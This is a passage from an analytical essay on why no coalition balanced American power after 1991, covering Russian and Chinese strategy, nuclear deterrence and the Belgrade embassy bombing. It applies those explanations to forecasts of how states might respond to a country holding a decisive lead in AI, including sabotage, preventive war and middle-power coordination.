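Primakov called for the triangle in Delhi three months before NATO's bombing began, but some later accounts connect it with the Kosovo war. Paul dates the call to the spring of 1999, and Rediff's reporter thought it had followed the bombing. To explain why the plan failed, Paul borrows another scholar's argument that the three governments came to think American military intervention in Kashmir, Chechnya or Xinjiang very unlikely. That might explain why nobody took up the plan after Kosovo, but it cannot explain why China turned it down before the war started.

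An analyst for the Carnegie Endowment (2000) thought that the worst outcome, a real bloc against the West, could form only after a series of major American and allied mistakes. Supporters of the benign-intent explanation would predict the same. The Jamestown Foundation's *Primakov's Russia/India/China Triangle Nears Realization* reports that China had warmed to cooperation with Russia and India by 2005, when Premier Wen Jiabao spoke in its favour in Delhi. He spoke of coordination among the three countries but did not promise mutual defence.

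### How Chinese leaders saw American power

China's refusal in 1998 fitted a policy it had followed since the start of the decade. The most ambitious study of that policy is *The Long Game* (2021) by Rush Doshi, an American scholar who joined the Biden administration after writing it. Doshi draws on a database he built of Chinese Communist Party documents, including the memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior officials. He found them in libraries, in bookshops in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and on Chinese shopping websites.

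Party leaders rank their statements, with the "line" the most important, followed by the "guideline" and then the "policy". Doshi traces how these changed over time. He argued in a Council on Foreign Relations webinar that a party this centralised would put its strategy into its texts. He also looks for the same strategy in China's military and political institutions and in what it did.

Doshi's main finding is that Chinese strategy depended on how powerful and how threatening China's leaders thought the United States was. Three events between 1989 and 1991 changed their view: the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square and the Western reaction to it, the American victory over Iraq, and the Soviet collapse. Chinese leaders had treated the United States almost as an ally against Moscow, but now saw it as a powerful country hostile to their system of government. Deng Xiaoping advised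 that China "hide its capabilities and bide its time", in Doshi's translation.

Doshi reads this as advice about how to compete with a stronger country, and he thinks it led to a strategy of "blunting" American influence in Asia. China joined regional institutions partly to stall American plans there, and sought trade agreements that would make economic pressure harder to apply. In a review of the book, Mastro (2022) cites Chinese military writers who worried after the Gulf War that their own forces closely resembled Iraq's defeated ones. They recommended weapons that a weaker army could use against a stronger one.

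The second change came after the financial crisis of 2008, which convinced Chinese leaders that the United States was weakening. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's 11th Ambassadorial Conference Signals Continuity and Change in Foreign Policy*, President Hu Jintao praised Deng's legacy in a July 2009 speech to China's ambassadors while hinting at changes to Deng's guideline. Doshi quotes the revised version as "actively accomplishing something" and connects it with China's more open pursuit of military reach and regional leadership. He dates a third, worldwide phase from about 2017, after Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans elected Donald Trump.

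The benign-intent explanation fits China poorly. It implies that Chinese leaders saw little danger in American power during the 1990s, but Doshi finds that they saw a great deal. Deng's own words support this finding. In November 1989 he told Julius Nyerere, the former president of Tanzania, that Western countries were fighting a third world war "without gunsmoke" to bring down socialist governments.

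The preponderance explanation does better. On Doshi's account, Chinese leaders resisted quietly while they thought the United States was very strong, and more openly once they thought it was declining. They still feared American hostility in 2008, so their strategy more likely changed because they saw American power differently. But the quiet resistance, which Doshi calls "blunting", was already a form of internal balancing. The American lead seems to have persuaded China to hide its resistance but not to abandon it, which is a weaker effect than Brooks and Wohlforth claim.

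The strength of this evidence depends partly on how Doshi interprets Party language. Chinese leaders usually wrote about "multipolarity" and "the international balance of forces", and he treats both as polite terms for the gap between Chinese and American power. That is plausible, though a more literal reader would find less about the United States in the texts. A reviewer for Lawfare objected that the statements Doshi quotes do not show that China wants to be the only superpower, but accepted that China had long regarded the American-led order as its main threat, which is the point that matters for explaining why no coalition formed.

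Doshi sets out his argument in the introduction to his book without mentioning nuclear weapons, perhaps partly because they had little to do with what Deng feared. Neither missiles nor a treaty with Russia could stop foreigners from encouraging the Party's opponents at home, so Chinese leaders could have felt seriously threatened and still seen no use for an alliance. In the condition for joining a coalition, g would be low because of both the kind of threat they faced and the size of the American lead.

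### The debate after the Belgrade bombing

On 8 May 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The Americans blamed a faulty map, but many Chinese officials did not believe them. The bombing is useful evidence because it suddenly worsened Chinese opinion of American intentions, while the power gap and the nuclear balance did not change.

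Over the following months, Chinese officials and scholars debated whether the country's strategy was still right. David Finkelstein, an American specialist on the Chinese military, reconstructed the debate in *China Reconsiders Its National Security* (2000). Since the 1980s the Party had held that "peace and development" were the main trend in the world, which justified putting economic growth ahead of the armed forces. Some participants now thought that judgement was out of date and that NATO might do in Asia what it had done in Yugoslavia. Paul quotes Cheng Guangzhong, who wrote in a Hong Kong newspaper that the United States was pursuing a "python strategy" of coiling around the world so that no country could stand up to it.

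China's leaders still judged that peace and development were the main trend, but they added that domination by the strong and military intervention were both increasing. Growth remained their priority. China broke off military exchanges and human rights talks with Washington and, as Paul reports, activated a hotline with Moscow, but it did not seek an alliance.

Trust in the United States cannot have held China back in 1999, because opinion of American intentions had become much worse and still no coalition followed. The decision to put growth first fits the preponderance explanation, because a government that expects to be much stronger in twenty years has good reason to avoid a contest now. It does not rule out the nuclear explanation, since leaders may have been willing to wait because they thought the country was safe in the meantime.

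### What Chinese strategists expected of a small nuclear force

Earlier evidence left it unclear whether China's leaders could have felt safe with a couple of dozen missiles. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), by Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, draws on Chinese military writings and interviews with Chinese experts. It found that Chinese strategists thought the country needed enough weapons to survive an attack and strike back, but did not have to match American numbers. The experts expected China to improve its force to keep that ability as American missile defences and conventional weapons improved. The paper appeared several years before China's much larger nuclear build-up became visible.

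This removes one objection to the nuclear explanation by making it believable that Chinese leaders were content with a small deterrent. But the strategists gave that deterrent a narrow purpose. China has promised since its first test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and officially it keeps them to prevent nuclear attack and nuclear blackmail. The nuclear explanation holds only if the weapons also prevent conquest by any means, including a conventional invasion. Chinese officials may well have assumed that no American president would rely on the promise during an invasion, but that is another inference about what they thought.

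In her later book, *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025), Cunningham argues that crises including the embassy bombing convinced Chinese leaders that they lacked ways to put pressure on the United States in a limited war, above all over Taiwan. Threats to use their small nuclear force would not have been believable, and their conventional forces were too weak. They invested instead in precise conventional missiles, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons. Her account supports Glenn's point about lesser disputes and gives no sign that Chinese leaders looked for an ally to make up for these weaknesses.

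Deng also valued nuclear weapons for the status they gave China. In 1988 he said that without its atomic and hydrogen bombs and its satellites, China would not have its standing as a great and influential country. Layne, who thinks states care about status as well as survival, could cite this remark more easily than Monteiro could.

### Reading what leaders chose to publish

All the Russian doctrines were public, and the officials who wrote them knew that foreigners would read them. In 1993 Russia wanted Western loans and good relations, so declaring that it had no enemies was useful whether or not its generals believed it. In 2000 it wanted NATO to be more careful, so it had a reason to write about nuclear weapons in alarming terms. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Russian military tried to play down the nuclear passages after their release. Party documents that Chinese leaders addressed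 to their own officials are somewhat better evidence, although the Party also decides which memoirs and speeches its publishers may print. Neither government has opened its main archives for the 1990s.

People also seldom write down what everyone around them takes for granted. If Russian officials all assumed that nobody would invade a country with thousands of warheads, they had no reason to write that Russia could therefore do without a great-power ally. The lack of such a passage is thus weak evidence against the nuclear explanation, though finding one would have been strong evidence for it.

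Suppose, for illustration, that a published text would contain the passage 20 per cent of the time if the nuclear explanation were the main one, and 5 per cent of the time if it were not. Someone who initially gave the nuclear explanation a one-in-three chance would raise it to two in three after finding the passage, but would lower it only to about 30 per cent after failing to find it.

Records of private decisions would be much more useful than further public doctrines. The most useful might be those from Beijing in December 1998, when Chinese officials were deciding how to answer Primakov. If they turned him down because they thought China's missiles already made it safe, the nuclear explanation would have the direct support it now lacks. If they were worried about losing American trade, or simply did not trust the Russians, nuclear deterrence would look much less important.

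## Predicting how states would respond to an AI leader

All three explanations are consistent with what happened after 1991, but they lead to different forecasts of how states would respond if one country were far ahead in AI. If nuclear weapons kept rivals from combining against the United States, rivals would stay passive only while their nuclear forces could survive an attack by the new leader. If American power discouraged them, an overwhelming AI lead would too, but a lead that was small, brief or easy to copy would encourage resistance. If they formed no coalition because they didn't expect the United States to attack them, their response would depend mostly on the AI leader's conduct and any believable limits on it.

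An AI leader here means a state whose lead in advanced AI gives it, or soon could give it, a large military and economic advantage. The United States is the obvious candidate, though nobody knows whether its lead will become that large or how long it would last. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than fourteen. Released models are an imperfect guide to this gap, because companies may use their best systems privately for months before selling them.

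### Three kinds of AI lead

The table applies the earlier joining condition, p × L × (1 − d) × g > c, to invented values. L is still 100 and c is still 1, but p, the chance of an attack, rises from 0.05 to 0.3 on the assumption that an AI leader would frighten other states more than the United States did in the 1990s.

| Kind of lead | p | d | g | Benefit of joining | Does a coalition form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
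| Large, but rivals' nuclear forces are safe | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 | No |
| Small and easy to copy, and rivals' nuclear forces are safe | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Overwhelming, and rivals' nuclear forces are exposed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.42 | No |

When the lead is large but nuclear forces are safe, supporters of the nuclear and preponderance explanations both expect rivals to stay passive. Only supporters of the benign-intent explanation expect the rivals' response to depend on how the leader behaves. With these numbers they would be wrong, because even if an attack were certain (p = 1), the benefit would rise only to 0.5.

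The nuclear and preponderance explanations predict different responses when the lead is small. Wohlforth's argument implies that rivals will resist once resistance might work. A defender of the strict nuclear view would answer that nuclear forces remove more of the danger than the table assumes. If d were 0.99, the benefit would be 0.18 and no coalition would form. A trusted leader would also face no coalition, since the benefit is only 0.3 when p is 0.05.

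The two explanations differ most on an overwhelming lead that exposes nuclear forces. According to the nuclear explanation, a government that lost its deterrent would need allies as badly as Prussia did in 1813, but according to the preponderance explanation, it would give in because allies could no longer help. The table's result matches the preponderance explanation only because g is so low. If a coalition could remove a tenth of the danger, the benefit would be 2.1, and the government would join.

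Timing matters here in a way it did not in 1991, because rivals who acted while the leader was still building an overwhelming lead might be able to stop it. If an early coalition could remove 60 per cent of the danger, the benefit of joining it would be 12.6, compared with 0.42 for a late one. Governments that were sure such a lead was coming should therefore act early or not at all. But they would not be sure, and if they thought the chance of such a lead was less than about 8 per cent, an early coalition would not be worth joining.

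### Could AI take away a rival's deterrent?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly distinguishes two kinds of AI lead. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could use AI to defeat others in conventional or cyber warfare but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear retaliation, and its rivals would be at its mercy.

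Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment doubt that the second kind would be easy to achieve. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, they pointed out that nuclear powers have always struggled to impose their wishes on one another. They think a state with a huge AI lead would have the same trouble as long as its rivals could still strike back. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of the interview, they accept that AI may help an attacker find targets, but expect physical limits and countermeasures to reduce the advantage.

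Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, takes the opposite view. No nuclear power has been able to disarm another without suffering terrible retaliation, but Pimpale thinks a large AI lead could make this possible. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, adds that nuclear weapons may protect a state only temporarily. The state could use that time to make its forces harder to destroy, but it would not do so fast enough if its AI was far behind.

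Even a nearly perfect first strike would leave the attacker open to retaliation. If AI helped the United States destroy 99 per cent of the 300 Chinese missiles in the earlier example, three would survive, and the president would have to trust defences that had never faced a real attack to stop all three. The essay's argument is strongest over a longer period, because a leader that kept improving would keep creating new dangers for its rivals to answer.

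Rivals may also react to a danger that turns out not to exist. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it far from clear that any country could use AI to gain lasting control over the others, and they list the demanding technical conditions this would require. But they warn that foreign governments may take the possibility more seriously as AI improves. Under the nuclear explanation, the forecast therefore depends on how safe leaders in Beijing and Moscow believe their nuclear forces are. China's slow response to American missile defences after 2002 suggests that its leaders can tolerate considerable doubt. A similar delay could be much more dangerous against an AI leader whose abilities changed every few months.

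### Sabotage in place of alliance

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to resist well before anyone has a monopoly, and to do so without an alliance. They are writing about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that tried to build it to dominate the others would have to expect them to disrupt the project, first through spying and covert interference and, if those failed, through open attack. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the major powers, because large AI projects are hard to protect.

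In their account, rivals would have reason to act because a state that succeeded could threaten everyone else's survival, and one that lost control of its AI could do so by accident. They criticise proposals for an American superintelligence project modelled on the Manhattan Project, because China would act before it knew which of these would happen.

If they are right, the absence of a coalition against an AI leader would not mean that rivals were passive. One capable saboteur would be enough, so rivals would not need to agree on a treaty or share the burden. Nuclear weapons might even encourage sabotage, because a state that can deter an invasion has less to fear from punishment after it damages a data centre. Beckley similarly thinks deterrence may make limited conventional war seem safer. The nuclear forces that supposedly kept China passive after 1991 could therefore make it more willing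 to sabotage an AI leader.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose, however. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but governments could easily disagree about whether a new data centre was part of a bid for dominance or served ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues see this problem and recommend inspections and clear warnings about which actions would bring which response. Sabotage is also a milder penalty than nuclear retaliation, which would destroy a country. It might only delay a project, and a determined leader could repair the damage and try again.

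The historical examples cited for deterrence by sabotage give it little support. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but the United States did neither and has lived with two nuclear-armed rivals ever since. Governments have attacked other countries' nuclear programmes, as Israel did in Syria, but the attacker was usually the stronger side, whereas deterrence by sabotage would often require the weaker side to attack first.

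*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay on the proposal, calls it compelling but rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI. It recommends restraint on both sides, mutual assurances and greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks.) They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. They took the idea partly from measures that steadied the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. In the joining condition, a country that followed their advice would keep its own d high, so a rival's breakthrough would frighten it less.

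In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three ways the race for AGI could lead to preventive war, the extreme form of resistance, and judge the probability low in absolute terms. The joining condition suggests one reason. An attack on a nuclear-armed leader could bring retaliation, which might raise the attacker's losses from 1 to 20 or more. Losses that large would exceed even the benefit of 12.6 from stopping an overwhelming lead early.

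Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting it. The leader would then be more tempted to strike than its followers, especially when one was about to catch up. Followers would have more to fear (a higher p) just as resistance became more promising (a higher g). A RAND version of the research, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, adds that the danger is greatest when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for reaching AGI first. Much therefore depends on governments' beliefs about AI, which can change faster than armies or arsenals.

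### Can an AI leader promise restraint?

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. They argue that reassuring them would serve American interests, because a frightened rival might start a war. Their answer bears directly on the benign-intent explanation, and it is not very encouraging if rivals are certain that the United States will gain decisive power.

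A government's good behaviour today may be weak evidence of how it would behave after a great shift in power. An aggressive government could act with restraint while other countries could still hurt it, then act aggressively once they no longer could. Public promises have the same weakness, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

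The other difficulty is that governments and their aims change, which is also Layne's objection to relying on American intentions. Patell and Guest think this objection is especially strong for AI, because nobody has ever held as much power as an AI leader would, and rivals may assume that such power would corrupt whoever held it. Decades of peaceful relations with Washington, the best evidence that American power is harmless, would therefore reassure other governments less than they did in the 1990s. The Greenland dispute gave even allies reason to question how long American promises will last.

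Patell and Guest look for limits that would still hold if the leading state changed its mind. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how their AI systems behave. The government could change who may authorise the use of such systems, and later perhaps adopt technical guarantees that made an attack on a rival's survival very hard or impossible. This resembles Ikenberry's argument about institutions, except that some of the limits would be built into the technology. But other governments would have to be able to check that the limits were in place, and a leader may be unwilling to let them inspect its most valuable systems.

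A coalition is easier to prevent if rivals are uncertain, which is the realistic case. A rival may doubt that decisive power is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that Washington would use it to destroy other states. If the rival gave each of the first two an even chance, it would put the probability of an overwhelming lead at one in four, and the benefit of an early coalition would fall from 12.6 to about 3. Washington could then keep the rival out of a coalition by reducing p from 0.3 to a little under 0.1, without persuading it that the danger was zero. If the rival expected to catch up within five years, the promise would only have to hold for that long.

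### A lead that rivals can see coming

The United States became the only superpower when the Soviet Union collapsed, but an AI leader would have to build its lead while other states watched. If Monteiro is right that an open bid for primacy provokes balancing, the lack of balancing after 1991 is a poor guide to how states would respond to an AI leader. His account also requires the leader to let its rivals' economies grow, a condition that American controls on AI chips could violate. If AI becomes as important to growth as many people in the industry expect, he would have to predict a stronger reaction than China has shown so far.

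France and Russia reached a political understanding in 1891 but did not complete their military alliance until January 1894. An AI lead that became decisive within a year or two could be in place before diplomats had agreed on the text of an alliance. But governments that foresaw this would have reason to start early and to prefer quicker responses than a treaty.

Rivals of an AI leader have several ways to respond besides forming an alliance. A rival can race to build the same systems, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb. A RAND report models this as a choice about whether to accelerate, in which each government weighs the advantage of being first against the risks of going faster. Neither government needs an ally to make that choice. A rival can also copy published methods, steal secrets, bargain for limits or buy access. None of these would have done much against the American navy in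 1995. Many countries can rent American AI by the month, an option China did not have with American aircraft carriers. A scholar who looked only for alliances could miss most of the resistance to an AI leader and much of the accommodation.

Private companies hold much of the American lead in AI, and they can sell it abroad or lose it through a single leak. The evidence in Patell and Guest suggests that commercial ownership may not reassure rivals, even though a company normally wants customers rather than territory. When AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the win as a sign of American state power.

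A coalition against an AI leader would also need different members. Russia and China could have pooled armies and missiles in 1999, but combining two countries' AI is harder if the best results come from the largest single projects. Russia would bring energy and weapons to such a partnership, but few advanced chips. The countries with the most influence over the American lead are American allies and partners. A Dutch company makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips, and Japanese and South Korean firms supply essential materials and memory. By refusing to cooperate, these countries could slow the United States more than Russia could, but they depend heavily on American protection.

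### Reasons to expect passivity

The behaviour of many governments in 2026 suggests that they would rather share in an AI lead than oppose it. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that on 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting the supplies, energy and infrastructure that advanced AI requires. The nine included Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, and the Netherlands and Germany were expected to follow. Most of the countries that could seriously obstruct American AI were thus joining Pax Silica, an American-led group, to help supply it.

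Other states have avoided choosing a side. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and three weeks later became a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative whose 28 other founders include Russia and Pakistan. According to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), Kazakhstan also signed a data-centre agreement worth up to $10 billion that involves the American chip company Nvidia. This is closer to seeking deals with both sides than to balancing against either. A government that can get chips from one side and cheap, openly available models from the other has little reason to oppose either.

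China, the one rival that might catch up with the United States, has chosen to talk to it about AI. In September 2026 the two countries announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting dangerous incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the two governments, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. In November, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

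All three explanations fit these facts, just as they fit the absence of a coalition. China can safely talk because its missiles still protect it, the smaller states may think resistance is hopeless, and American allies may still expect more help than harm from the United States. The nuclear explanation gives the strongest reason to expect this to continue. If Lalwani and Winter-Levy are right, a lead in AI will give the United States richer companies and better weapons but no safe way to attack Russia or China, so those two governments will need each other's protection no more than they did in 1999.

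But all of this happened while the American lead was modest. Governments willing to buy from a country seven months ahead might behave differently towards one that was five years ahead and could cut them off.

### Reasons to expect resistance

Some of the same governments are already looking for ways to depend less on the United States and China. In the autumn of 2026, twenty countries and the European Union jointly called for measures to control the most capable AI models. Norway and Finland led the effort, and Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Canada's AI minister also called for like-minded countries to build and govern AI together. But Australia, Singapore and the Emirates later signed the American declaration in November, so at least three signatories saw no contradiction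 between limiting the most capable AI and helping the leading country develop it.

Supporters of such coalitions do not claim they could match the leaders. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can equal American or Chinese AI alone, but that together these countries could preserve some freedom of choice. The columnist Gideon Rachman is more doubtful. He writes in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make smaller countries even more dependent. A longer text of the column, Búsqueda's *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias*, credits the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, with real progress. Canada has joined a European defence-buying programme, agreed a trade treaty with South-East Asian countries and promised to develop satellites that do not rely on the United States.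 But Rachman sees little chance that Europe or Japan will catch up in AI.

If he is right, g is low for these countries, and the preponderance explanation predicts that their cooperation will stay limited. They could still raise the leader's costs by withholding chip-making equipment, data or access to their markets. By Brooks and Wohlforth's standard, this would count as balancing only if the countries gave up something valuable to do it. So far they have mostly issued statements and signed trade agreements.

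China has more power to resist and fewer reasons to trust American restraint. The dialogue does not limit what either country may build. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that Bessent, speaking in New York in November, offered exchanges on how to test advanced models but did not commit to slowing down. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the meeting in Shenzhen did not settle the dispute over advanced chips. An incident channel may prevent a war that neither side wants, but it would not reassure a Chinese government that believed the United States was about to gain decisive power.

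The best reason to expect resistance is that China would see the danger while it could still act. In 1991 the American lead already existed, and China could not have reversed it for decades. In AI, China is a short distance behind, has its own chip industry and knows where many of the largest American data centres are. Doshi's account of Chinese strategy after 2008 suggests that China's leaders respond to their chances of success. They might also decide to act if they thought those chances were about to disappear.

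Such resistance would probably start with each state's own preparations rather than an alliance. China could get more protection from additional missiles, faster AI development and preparations for sabotage than from a Russian promise to fight, and it could begin all three alone. A coalition would become more likely if an AI lead threatened both Russia's and China's nuclear forces. They would then share a danger to their survival, as Stalin and Churchill did in 1941, and each would have something the other needed, since Russia has the larger nuclear arsenal and China has the stronger AI industry.
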